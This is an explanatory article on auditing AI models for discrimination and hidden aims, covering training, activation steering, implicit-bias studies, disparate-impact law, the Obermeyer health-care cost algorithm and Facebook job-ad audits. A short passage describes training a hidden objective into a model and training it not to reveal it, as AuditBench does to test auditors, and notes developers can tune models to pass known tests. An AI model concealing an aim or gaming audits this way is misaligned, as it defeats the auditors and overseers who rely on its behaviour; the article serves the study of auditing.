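# Auditing trained AI models for hidden discrimination or predatory aims

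## What it means to audit a trained model for bias or a harmful aim

An audit of an AI model is a structured examination of whether the model has a specified property, such as treating racial groups differently. Regulators, academics, journalists and the companies that own the models all carry out audits. The models discussed here help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, extra medical care or a particular advert. They range from formulas that fit on a page to neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Scholars disagree about how much an examiner can learn from a neural network and whether a court could rely on the findings.

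### How a network comes to predict its target

A lender might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its developers first choose a target variable, the quantity the model is to predict or maximise. This might be whether a past borrower repaid within three years, written as 1 or 0. They then collect past borrowers' records, using income, debts, postcode and so on as inputs. The model, a neural network, multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. It repeats this over several layers, and the last layer outputs the predicted chance of repayment.

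At the start the weights are random and the predictions are useless. A training program then measures the error over all n records, for example as the average squared gap between prediction and outcome:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is one borrower's inputs, yᵢ is what that borrower did, w stands for all the weights, and f is the network's prediction. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. After many thousands of steps, the predictions fit the records well.

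During training, no one supplies a reason why people repay. If borrowers from one postcode repaid less often, weights that mark down that postcode reduce the error, so training will tend to produce them. The effect is spread over a great many weights, each of which is also used in other calculations, so a person who prints out the weights won't find a rule such as "deduct points for this postcode". Examining the training records isn't enough either, because the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on choices such as the network's design and the learning algorithm (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

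Researchers who want to look inside therefore tend to study the network while it runs. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. If you treat that list as the coordinates of a point, inputs with something in common often lie towards the same side of the space. Subtracting the average activation for sentences about men from the average for sentences about women gives a direction in that space along which gender varies, though it may also pick up any other differences between the two sets of sentences. Finding such a direction shows that the network carries information about gender. To learn whether the output depends on that information, researchers steer the network, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it, and see whether the behaviour changes.

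### Four meanings of "hidden objective"

People use the phrase for four rather different situations, and evidence that would expose one of them can be useless for another.

The simplest kind of hidden aim is one that the model's owner chose and did not disclose. A betting company might tell its customers that a model picks offers they will enjoy, while its engineers train the model to maximise customers' losses. People at the company are keeping this aim secret, but it is not hidden in the network. The target variable is in the company's code, and probably in its emails too.

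An owner can also cause harm unintentionally by choosing a target variable for an ordinary commercial reason. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its ranking formulas gave five times as much weight to "reactions", such as the angry-face emoji, as to "likes". The change amplified emotional content, and Facebook's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

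Harm can also enter through the training data without anyone choosing it. People seem to pick up prejudice this way too. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* tested human participants with words that people do not consciously rate as good or bad but that tend to appear in text near pleasant or unpleasant ones. These pairings alone affected how readily participants judged other words and pictures. A network trained on text learns almost entirely from which words appear together. "Objective" is a loose term for the result, since the network is only predicting text, but the effect on a job applicant may be the same as if someone had intended it.

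Finally, someone can train an aim into a model and train the model not to reveal it. Researchers do this to test auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on language models with hidden behaviours that the researchers planted, so they can check whether the auditors' findings are correct. A dishonest supplier could use the same method to hide a harmful aim.

### "Implicit bias" in people and in networks

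Associations absorbed from data are often called implicit bias, a term from psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) illustrates it with an imaginary man, Frank, who believes women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but might still distrust feedback from female colleagues or hire men over equally qualified women.

The Implicit Association Test is the best-known test for implicit bias in people. A participant sorts words to the left or right of a screen as fast as possible. In one round, "female" shares a side with "family" and "male" with "career". In another, the pairings are swapped. Most people are faster and make fewer mistakes when the pairings fit the stereotype, and the score is based on that difference. In one review of more than 700,000 people who took a race version, over 70% of white participants more easily associated black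 faces with negative words.

The meaning of such a score is less clear. Psychologists at first defined implicit attitudes as ones that people cannot accurately identify in themselves, but later findings have put that in doubt. The score is also of limited use for predicting how a given person will behave. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* describes the test's power to predict real-world discrimination as modest, but acknowledges that small effects may matter across a whole society.

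Applied to a network, "implicit bias" means that the model does well on direct tests for prejudice but produces stereotyped associations or decisions when the task doesn't mention prejudice. This is narrower than the human meaning, because a network has no reaction times worth measuring and no sincere beliefs to contrast them with. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), who say expressly that they do not mean to anthropomorphise, showed this bias in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* with GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. On ambiguous questions designed to elicit stereotypes, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. But when told to write "black" or "white" after each of sixteen words, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

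Bai and colleagues score such a list by adding the share of words paired with "white" that are pleasant to the share of words paired with "black" that are unpleasant, then subtracting 1. GPT-4's list scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1, the maximum. If six of the eight words in each group fit the stereotype, the score would be 0.5, and an even split would give 0. Across eight models and about 33,600 prompts, they found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

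One can object that the prompt forces a choice, and that "black" is also a colour. *Aligned but Blind* (2025), a later study of the same kind of pairing, addresses the second objection by defining an association as biased whenever it can plausibly be read as racial. That rule seems reasonable for studying how readers will interpret a text, but weak for proving discrimination. In Bai and colleagues' own results, the effect shrank when they replaced the colour words with African or Arab names and disappeared with Asian or Hispanic names, which suggests that the objection about colour has some force.

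The decision tests are closer to what an auditor needs. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive job. The models tested are old, so the results don't describe models on sale today. They still show that a model with no apparent bias on direct questions may make biased decisions.

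### What an auditor can get access to

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, as most people do with ChatGPT. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car; having the weights as well would be like being able to inspect every component. A major advantage of a black-box test is that it provides evidence about the same model that will make the decisions. The auditor can also test the model on invented applicants before it goes into use.

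Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the limits of auditing a model only through its inputs and outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.

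White-box access adds the model's weights and activations. An auditor can look for directions in the activations and steer the model along them, search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or train it a little further to see whether dormant behaviour appears. Casper and colleagues call intermediate levels of access grey-box. For instance, the auditor might see the probability the model gives to each possible answer. These probabilities can matter a good deal in a bias audit, because two candidates may both get a "yes", one at 95% and the other at 51%.

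Auditors can also use evidence from outside the model. Training data can show that a group hardly appears in the records, or that past decisions were slanted. It can't show how the finished model treats anyone, since the same data can produce many models. Company documents include design memos, source code, internal test results and the definition of the target variable. An auditor who had read Facebook's ranking formula in 2017 would have seen the fivefold weight at once and could have asked Facebook to justify it, but couldn't have predicted from the formula alone which posts it would push up the feed.

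Documents are the natural place to look for evidence of what the owner intended. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent when assigning blame, and that a trained model gives no insight into its developers' reasoning.

### The legal terms, and one ratio worked through

US civil rights law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and a claimant usually has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

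In practice, proxies make disparate treatment harder to distinguish from disparate impact. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait, as a postcode or the name of a college often does. Deleting the race column from the lender's records therefore does not rule out discrimination, because a network can recover much of the missing information from the remaining columns. An employer who uses postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants engages in disparate treatment, but if a model learned to give weight to the postcode during training and nobody noticed, disparate impact is the more natural claim.

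One of the two standard ways to look for discrimination from outside is the paired test, which compares two inputs that differ only in a protected trait or a signal of it. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of Cen and Alur's paper, traces the method to studies of human employers. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés in reply to real job adverts. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with African-American-sounding names. If a model's answer changes with the name, the name is the cause, provided the auditor has repeated the query often enough to rule out random variation. An unchanged answer proves less, because any bias that works through details the auditor left the same, such as the postcode and the college, is present in both versions.

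The other way is to count outcomes. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a screening model passes 50 of 100 White applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants:

impact ratio = (30/100) ÷ (50/100) = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

The benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 guidelines in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the agency that enforces US law on job discrimination. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The model in the example falls well below that ratio and would have had to pass 40 Black applicants to reach it. The EEOC now proposes to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

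The 0.80 threshold is only a rule of thumb, as the guidelines explain. The ratio can mislead when groups are small. If a model passes 3 of 10 people in one group and 5 of 10 in another, the ratio is 0.60, but a gap at least that wide would occur about two times in three if the eight who passed had been picked at random. With 100 people in each group, of whom 30 and 50 pass, the ratio is the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide less than once in a hundred times. A ratio above 0.80 can still count against an employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. An employer with a low ratio may have a defence if it can validate the procedure, for example by showing that the scores predict important elements of job performance.

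The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose measuring "unjustified" disparities instead. Their approach would flag an employer if applicants from one group got jobs more often than similarly qualified applicants from another, even if nobody meant to discriminate or took race into account. This is closer to what disparate-impact law is about, but it requires agreement on what "similarly qualified" means and good data on qualifications.

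### Where the disagreement lies

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues have defended the most hopeful view, that an algorithm is easier to examine for discrimination than a person is. Cen and Alur give a practical reason. An auditor can rerun a query on a model, but to test a firm's human recruiters in the same way, the auditor would have to assemble everyone involved in hiring, give them a set of applications and hope that they judged as they normally do. The recruiters could also misreport whom they prefer.

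Some would audit a model only by testing its outputs. An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects loses the job however the model reached its decision, and disparate-impact law concerns results. Output tests also work on any kind of model and spare companies from handing over trade secrets, which helps explain why companies like them. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur take a milder position than Google, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and that some questions need more.

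Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit must examine a model's internals and documentation. Their argument is strongest for faults that appear only on rare inputs and for developers who tune a model to pass the test. But someone must still show that the patterns an auditor finds in the activations drive the model's decisions. A lending model's activations may contain a direction that tracks race but has no effect on who gets a loan, and reporting that direction as bias would be a false alarm. An audit's false-alarm rate, meaning how often it flags a sound model, matters as much to a court as how often it catches a faulty one.

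On a stricter view, a model whose reasons nobody can explain should not make such decisions at all, however well it does on tests. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, raises the worry behind this view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warning that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows looks to existing civil rights law for protection. Those who would exclude opaque models altogether want rejected applicants to have a reason that a person can check, which a table of selection rates does not provide. But the decisions would then go back to human recruiters and loan officers, whose stated reasons are not easy to check either.

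## The argument that algorithms are easier to examine than people, and a health-care algorithm that tested it

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Jon Kleinberg and Jens Ludwig, with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, begin with the difficulty of checking a human decision-maker's reasons. They claim that discrimination will be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, but only if the law makes companies keep the right records. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

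### Why discrimination by people is hard to prove

In one hypothetical case, a woman sues a real estate firm that has hired fewer women than men. She has more years of schooling than the men who got jobs. The firm replies that it gives more weight to work experience, and the men had more of it. Her lawyers suspect that the firm thought of this reason afterwards, but they have no formula to check, because the managers looked at each application as a whole and picked whoever seemed the best worker. None of the managers says anything on the witness stand that reveals bias, and the court has no good way to find out whether experience decided who was hired.

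Managers may lie about why they made a hiring decision, but they may also not know. The psychologists Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when more bystanders were around. Afterwards, the subjects persistently denied that the other people had influenced them. A hiring manager who sincerely denies taking sex into account could be wrong in the same way, and can't reliably say how they would have treated the same application from a man.

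Statistics about past decisions are of limited help in proving discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia showed that courts there imposed the death penalty at a higher rate when the offender was Black and the victim White, but the Supreme Court held that he needed proof of discrimination in his own case. Employers also often have too few records. If a firm made ten hires in five years and can name twenty qualifications that might matter, hardly any two applicants will differ only by sex. Even a shop cashier could be judged on balancing the till, punctuality, repeat customers, or total sales.

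Kleinberg and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call it impossible to experiment with human decision-makers. Mullainathan, one of those colleagues, co-wrote the 2004 experiment with fictitious résumés. The measure of unjustified disparity that Jung and colleagues propose also applies to both human and algorithmic decisions. But although the résumé experiment detected discrimination across many employers in Boston and Chicago, it could not show why a particular employer turned down a particular applicant, which is what a claimant like the woman in the example needs.

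### The trainer and the screener

What people call "the algorithm" is usually two algorithms, a screener and a trainer. The screener takes one applicant's characteristics and returns a prediction, such as expected sales. The trainer builds the screener from past cases. For the lender described earlier, the finished network is the screener, and the program that adjusted its weights is part of the trainer.

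People decide which past cases to give the trainer, which target variable to predict and which inputs to use. Before using the screener, they check its predictions on cases held back from training. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the screener follows mechanically from these human choices, so an investigator who has examined all of them has checked every way the design could have added bias.

They concede that algorithms are opaque in an important sense, because nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code without running it. They call this a mathematical impossibility rather than a limit on human intelligence. The result they have in mind concerns computer programs in general. For a single network that always finishes its calculation, the obstacle is more practical, since nobody can try every input. They also concede that a list of a model's inputs can mislead, because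 it may omit race but include a proxy for it.

They answer that a court doesn't need to read the code. The court has to decide whether discrimination caused a gap, say in the rates at which a firm hires men and women. They think it can do this by examining what went into the trainer and running experiments on the screener.

### Where bias can enter

The target variable is the most consequential choice. A police force that trains a hiring model to predict arrests will favour people who are good at making arrests over those who are good at gaining a neighbourhood's trust. If a data-entry firm measures its staff by hours at the desk rather than by how much they enter, the measure may count against women with more to do at home. Targets that record human judgements are especially risky, because a model trained to predict whom managers hired will reproduce the managers' prejudices. Kleinberg and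 colleagues cite press accounts suggesting that this may have happened at Amazon, which dropped a recruiting tool that favoured men.

Bias can also come from the inputs. An employer might buy rankings of four-year colleges, which White students attend at higher rates, but collect no comparable data on two-year colleges. Or it might record which high school each applicant went to but not their grades, so a student who did very well at a poor school looks the same as everyone else there.

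Removing a protected trait from a model's inputs can make discrimination worse. Suppose managers' ratings are informative about men, but prejudiced managers give every woman the lowest score. A model without information about sex must interpret everyone's ratings the same way, so it marks women down. With that information, the model can learn that the ratings predict nothing about women and ignore women's ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect for race in a simulation of college admissions that used records of US students. They held the share of admitted students who would go on to earn low grades at 14%. The admitted class was 7% Black when the model did not use race and 19% Black when it did. US law often forbids using race this way, so a company could not safely copy the method, but the result does mean that removing race from the inputs is a poor defence of a model's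 fairness.

The third route is the training procedure, including the sample of past cases. A malicious firm could hire the least productive minority applicants for a while to create a bad track record for the model to learn from. More often, the sample is skewed by accident. Performance records exist only for people who were hired, so if a manager who feels threatened by competent women hires only women who interviewed badly, the model will learn that women perform worse than their applications suggest.

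Kleinberg and colleagues express this as a sum. Let D(v) be the average of some quantity v in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the target variable, h the best prediction of g that the available inputs allow, and t the score the trained screener actually gives. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

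Suppose men score 9 points higher than women on average, but their true productivity is only 2 points higher. If the gap is 5 points in the target variable and 6 in the best available prediction, then the choice of target added 3 points, the inputs added 1 and the training procedure added 3. The remaining 2 points reflect a real difference in productivity, which may itself come from unequal schooling or other disadvantages.

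The equation is true by cancellation and doesn't show an auditor how to find f. Few employers know applicants' true productivity, or they would have used it as the target. To measure how much bias the target added, an auditor needs an independent measure of what the model was supposed to predict.

### What an investigator could ask, and the records needed

If the real estate firm in the lawsuit had screened applicants with an algorithm, the woman's lawyers would have had much more evidence to examine. Their experts could run paired tests on the screener and compare its acceptance rates over thousands of invented applicants. Suppose they find that men and women with the same record get the same score, but that the firm trained the model to predict sales in an employee's first year, a target that disadvantages women. Suppose also that when they retrain the model to predict sales over two years,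 the disadvantage disappears and the firm's total sales barely change. Kleinberg and colleagues think the firm would then find it hard to defend its original choice of target.

An algorithm can even help establish whether a firm intended to discriminate. A firm might say it trained its model to predict attendance because it values attendance most. If years of performance reviews and promotion decisions show that it previously gave attendance little weight, that contradiction counts against the firm even without a confession.

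Two further tests could expose tampering. An outsider can train a new model on the firm's data. If it predicts the target much better than the firm's model does, the firm was careless or hid something. The outsider can also feed the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than White applicants. If the resulting screener still prefers White applicants, the trainer is suspect.

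The retraining test can miss discrimination, though, because the same data can produce models that differ in fairness. A firm could train fifty models, find several that predict equally well and choose the one that selects the fewest Black applicants. An outsider who retrained the model would get no better accuracy and would have no reason to object. The law could catch this only by making firms keep the models they rejected.

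Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make them available for examination and experiment. They acknowledge that this could be expensive, since web search and online advertising systems retrain constantly on new data and their owners may not save past versions. As a precedent, they cite the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which made firms record every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market. Trade secrets are another obstacle, because public agencies often buy their algorithms from companies that don't want to reveal how the algorithms work. Chicago Booth's summary of the argument, *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, also says companies are likely to resist because of cost and confidentiality.

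### A model that predicted cost instead of need

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, an audit of a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such models are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The extra care includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments, so places are limited. At the hospital studied, the model gave every patient a risk score. The programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider whether their patients above the 55th would benefit.

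The researchers had the scores the model had given to real patients, the insurance claims it used as inputs, the definition of its target variable, and the patients' medical records for the following year. Their analysis did not use the model's weights. This access was neither purely black-box nor fully white-box. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015.

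Their test was whether a given score means the same thing for both groups. If R is the risk score and Y is an outcome such as illness, the model is unbiased when

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where E stands for the average. In words, Black and White patients with equal scores should turn out equally ill. The answer depends entirely on which outcome the auditor puts in for Y.

The model passed when cost was the outcome. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

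The algorithm failed badly when judged on illness. At the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

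The explanation was the model's target variable, total medical spending. The manufacturer had deliberately excluded race from the inputs, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that those who saw a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

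A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. The count would tend to miss more illness in the group that receives less care, so the real gap is probably wider than the one the researchers measured.

### How an accurate prediction shuts out sicker patients

In a made-up example, two groups, A and B, have 60 patients each. In each group, ten patients have one chronic condition, ten have two, and so on up to six, so the groups are equally ill. Patients in group A receive $2,000 of care a year for each condition. Patients in group B have more trouble getting to a clinic and receive $1,500.

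| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost, group A | Yearly cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

Suppose each patient's spending stays the same from year to year. A model that uses last year's spending as an input can then predict next year's cost perfectly without data on group membership. At a predicted cost of $6,000, patients in group A have three conditions and patients in group B have four.

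Suppose a care programme gives its 40 places to the patients with the highest predicted costs. It admits everyone predicted to cost at least $8,000, which includes patients in group A with four, five or six conditions but only those in group B with six. Group B gets 10 places. Ten patients in group A with four conditions get in ahead of ten in group B with five. If the programme ranked patients by number of conditions instead, it would admit everyone with five or six, and each group would get 20 places.

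More accuracy can't fix this, because the predictions are already perfect. A more powerful network or more data would at best reproduce the spending gap more closely. Adding group membership as an input helped in the college admissions simulation, but it would not help here because the model would still be predicting cost.

### What changed when the researchers changed the target

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias in two ways, and the results differ considerably. In one, they simulated replacing a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which are not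 available to any model in advance.

In the other, they trained three new models in the same way on the same data, again without race, changing only the target variable. The table gives results for the top 3% of scores among patients the researchers had kept out of training. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
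|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% better indicates what a real replacement model could do. However, the model that predicts illness captures fewer of the most expensive patients, and a health system that mainly wanted to save money could give that as a reason to keep the old target. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes do not reduce costs overall, and that they work mainly by preventing the medical crises that lead to emergency and hospital treatment.

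The study also examined the choices of the doctors who made the final decision for many patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates, would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Enrolling those with the most predicted illness within each band would have made it 26.9%. So the doctors corrected little of the model's bias. The researchers couldn't tell why from the records, but they could trace the model's bias to a single decision and test alternatives to it. This comparison is some of the best support for Kleinberg and colleagues' claim, because it comes from the same hospital and the same patients.

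After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model's design, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. When the paper was published, they were still working on a version for general use.

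Other researchers have since used the case to study the choice of target and inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a method called AEquity on publicly available data labelled with the same three targets. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, split equally by race, was enough to identify the target that led to the least bias. That would help auditors who can't get tens of thousands of records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the target is flawed. For example, distance from a clinic may predict spending well but barely predict illness, so adding it would worsen the choice of patients even though it made the cost prediction more accurate.

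In 2020, Congress asked a federal agency to review race-based algorithms in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. One such formula estimates kidney function and adjusts the result for race, implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. Anyone who read the formula could see the adjustment. The cost model did not use race, so a review that only checked whether race was an input would have missed its bias.

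### How well the case supports the argument

The case fits the argument closely. People introduced the fault when they chose the target variable, and researchers found and largely fixed it without reading a network's weights. The test is not fully independent, because Mullainathan co-wrote both papers.

However, transparency about the target was not enough on its own. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries published an evaluation of the ten most widely used models of this type, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The target was public and standard across the industry, but finding the problem took someone who had both the scores and the medical records and thought to compare them. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they were working with a hospital. A patient who suspected unfair treatment would have had neither kind of data, which is why Kleinberg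 and colleagues' proposal depends so much on a legal right to the records.

In court, the study would be strong evidence of disparate impact. It measures a large gap, identifies the practice that caused it and offers an alternative that reduces it, and the manufacturer confirmed the result. The experts produced the same kind of evidence in the imagined case against the real estate firm. The study would be weak evidence of disparate treatment, because the manufacturer had excluded race and followed industry practice, and predicting cost is a plausible choice for a programme partly meant to save money. A company that chose cost in order to exclude Black patients would have produced the same numbers, so a court would need emails, memos or testimony to determine intent.

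### Whether the argument extends to general language models

Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to decisions that an organisation makes many times, with a specified outcome to predict and a fixed, stored trainer, screener and set of training data. Other kinds of algorithm, they say, need a separate analysis. A general language model that an employer uses to rank job applicants is one of these other kinds. Its developer trained it to predict text, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Nobody chose a measure of job performance for it to predict. If a court asked why the developer picked that training target, the developer could answer honestly without explaining why the model ranked a particular applicant ninth.

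Without a relevant target, several of the tests no longer work. An expert can't replace first-year sales with two-year sales, because the model was never trained to predict sales. Retraining it from scratch would require the developer's data and far more money than a lawsuit over a job is likely to justify. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms are easier to examine because building one forces people to be far more specific than human decisions usually require. But an employer can tell a language model to pick the strongest candidates, which is about as vague as a manager saying he was looking for "good workers".

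An auditor can still experiment on the screener, repeating paired tests as often as necessary, as researchers who study hiring with language models do, provided that the supplier hasn't altered or withdrawn the model. An auditor could also make the central comparison from the health-care study, which needs only the scores and an independent measure of the outcome. For example, an employer could check whether men and women whom the model scored equally went on to perform equally well. But it would have performance ratings only for the people it hired, and those ratings might themselves be biased.

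A record-keeping law for such systems would have to make employers keep different records: their exact instructions to the model, the model's version and settings, every application and score, and every case in which a recruiter overruled the ranking. An auditor could use these records to establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but finding the cause would be harder. The auditor can reword the instructions to check whether they are responsible. But if the bias comes from the text the model learned from, or from later training on people's ratings, an outsider would need the developer's help or have to study the network's activations, which Kleinberg and colleagues expected to be unnecessary.

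Auditing is easier when an employer trains a language model further on its own records, such as past performance reviews, because someone has then chosen a target variable. An auditor can ask what that target leaves out and try another, starting from the same general model each time. But every version would start with whatever associations the general model had already learned, and changing the target might not remove them.

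## Facebook job adverts tested from outside the system

The researchers who audited the health-care model had its scores, its target variable and the patients' medical records. Those who tested Facebook's advertising system could only place adverts and read Facebook's reports on who had seen them, as any paying customer can. They showed that Facebook sent some job adverts mainly to men and others mainly to women when the advertiser had asked for neither, but they could not show why. Authorities in the United States and Europe dealt with this missing explanation in different ways.

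### How Facebook chooses who sees an advert

An advertiser writes the text, picks a picture, sets a budget and defines an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The budget seldom stretches to everyone in the audience, so Facebook has to choose among them. Each time it has space to show a user an advert, it runs an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that user, and the one with the highest "total value" wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

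total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a learned model's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. Facebook usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a haulage firm bids $2 per click on an advert for drivers, and the model predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. If the quality score is 0.01, the advert is worth 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 in the man's auction and 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 in the woman's. If a rival advert is worth 0.05 in both auctions, the haulage firm's advert wins the man's auction and loses the woman's. The woman therefore doesn't learn of the vacancy, even though the firm wanted drivers of either sex.

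### Same audience, same budget, different adverts

Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts to find out whether this happened in practice (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). They ran sets of adverts at the same time, for the same audience and on the same budget, and varied the content. A single advert might reach 60% men just because more men were online that evening, or because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. Those conditions affect every advert in a set alike, so if one reaches 90% men and another 15%, the difference has to come from the adverts' content and what Facebook does with it.

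Keeping the budget constant mattered. When the researchers ran one advert on budgets from $1 to $50 a day, men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach. An employer who spends little may therefore reach mostly men even if Facebook makes no prediction about who wants the job.

The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different photographs for each. Facebook showed the adverts for lumber work to an audience over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver adverts was 75% Black. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after correction for 55 comparisons. The audiences for housing adverts also varied by race, from 51% to over 72% Black.

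Facebook reports the sex and location of the people who see an advert but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so a viewer's location indicated their probable race. They had to exclude the views from outside the chosen areas, which were about 10% of the total. For the housing adverts, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case people in one city were more interested in luxury flats.

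Facebook might have shown the lumber adverts to more men because men had clicked on them. To test this, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them about 98% transparent. A person saw a blank white square, but the image data was still in the file. When the adverts were targeted at all US adults, men made up about 60% of the people shown the "male" squares and about 45% of those shown the "female" ones, similar to the results for the visible versions. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so the researchers inferred from the outputs alone that Facebook's software had classified the images itself and used the result to choose the audience.

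Ali and colleagues call their results "skew" and do not claim that all of it is discrimination. They also note that their results apply only to their own adverts, and that another employer's lumber advert might reach different people.

### Ruling out qualifications

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. A court might accept that explanation, because US employment law allows some preferences based on the qualifications a job requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed an experiment to rule it out. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at employers or in trades with very different proportions of women.

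| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
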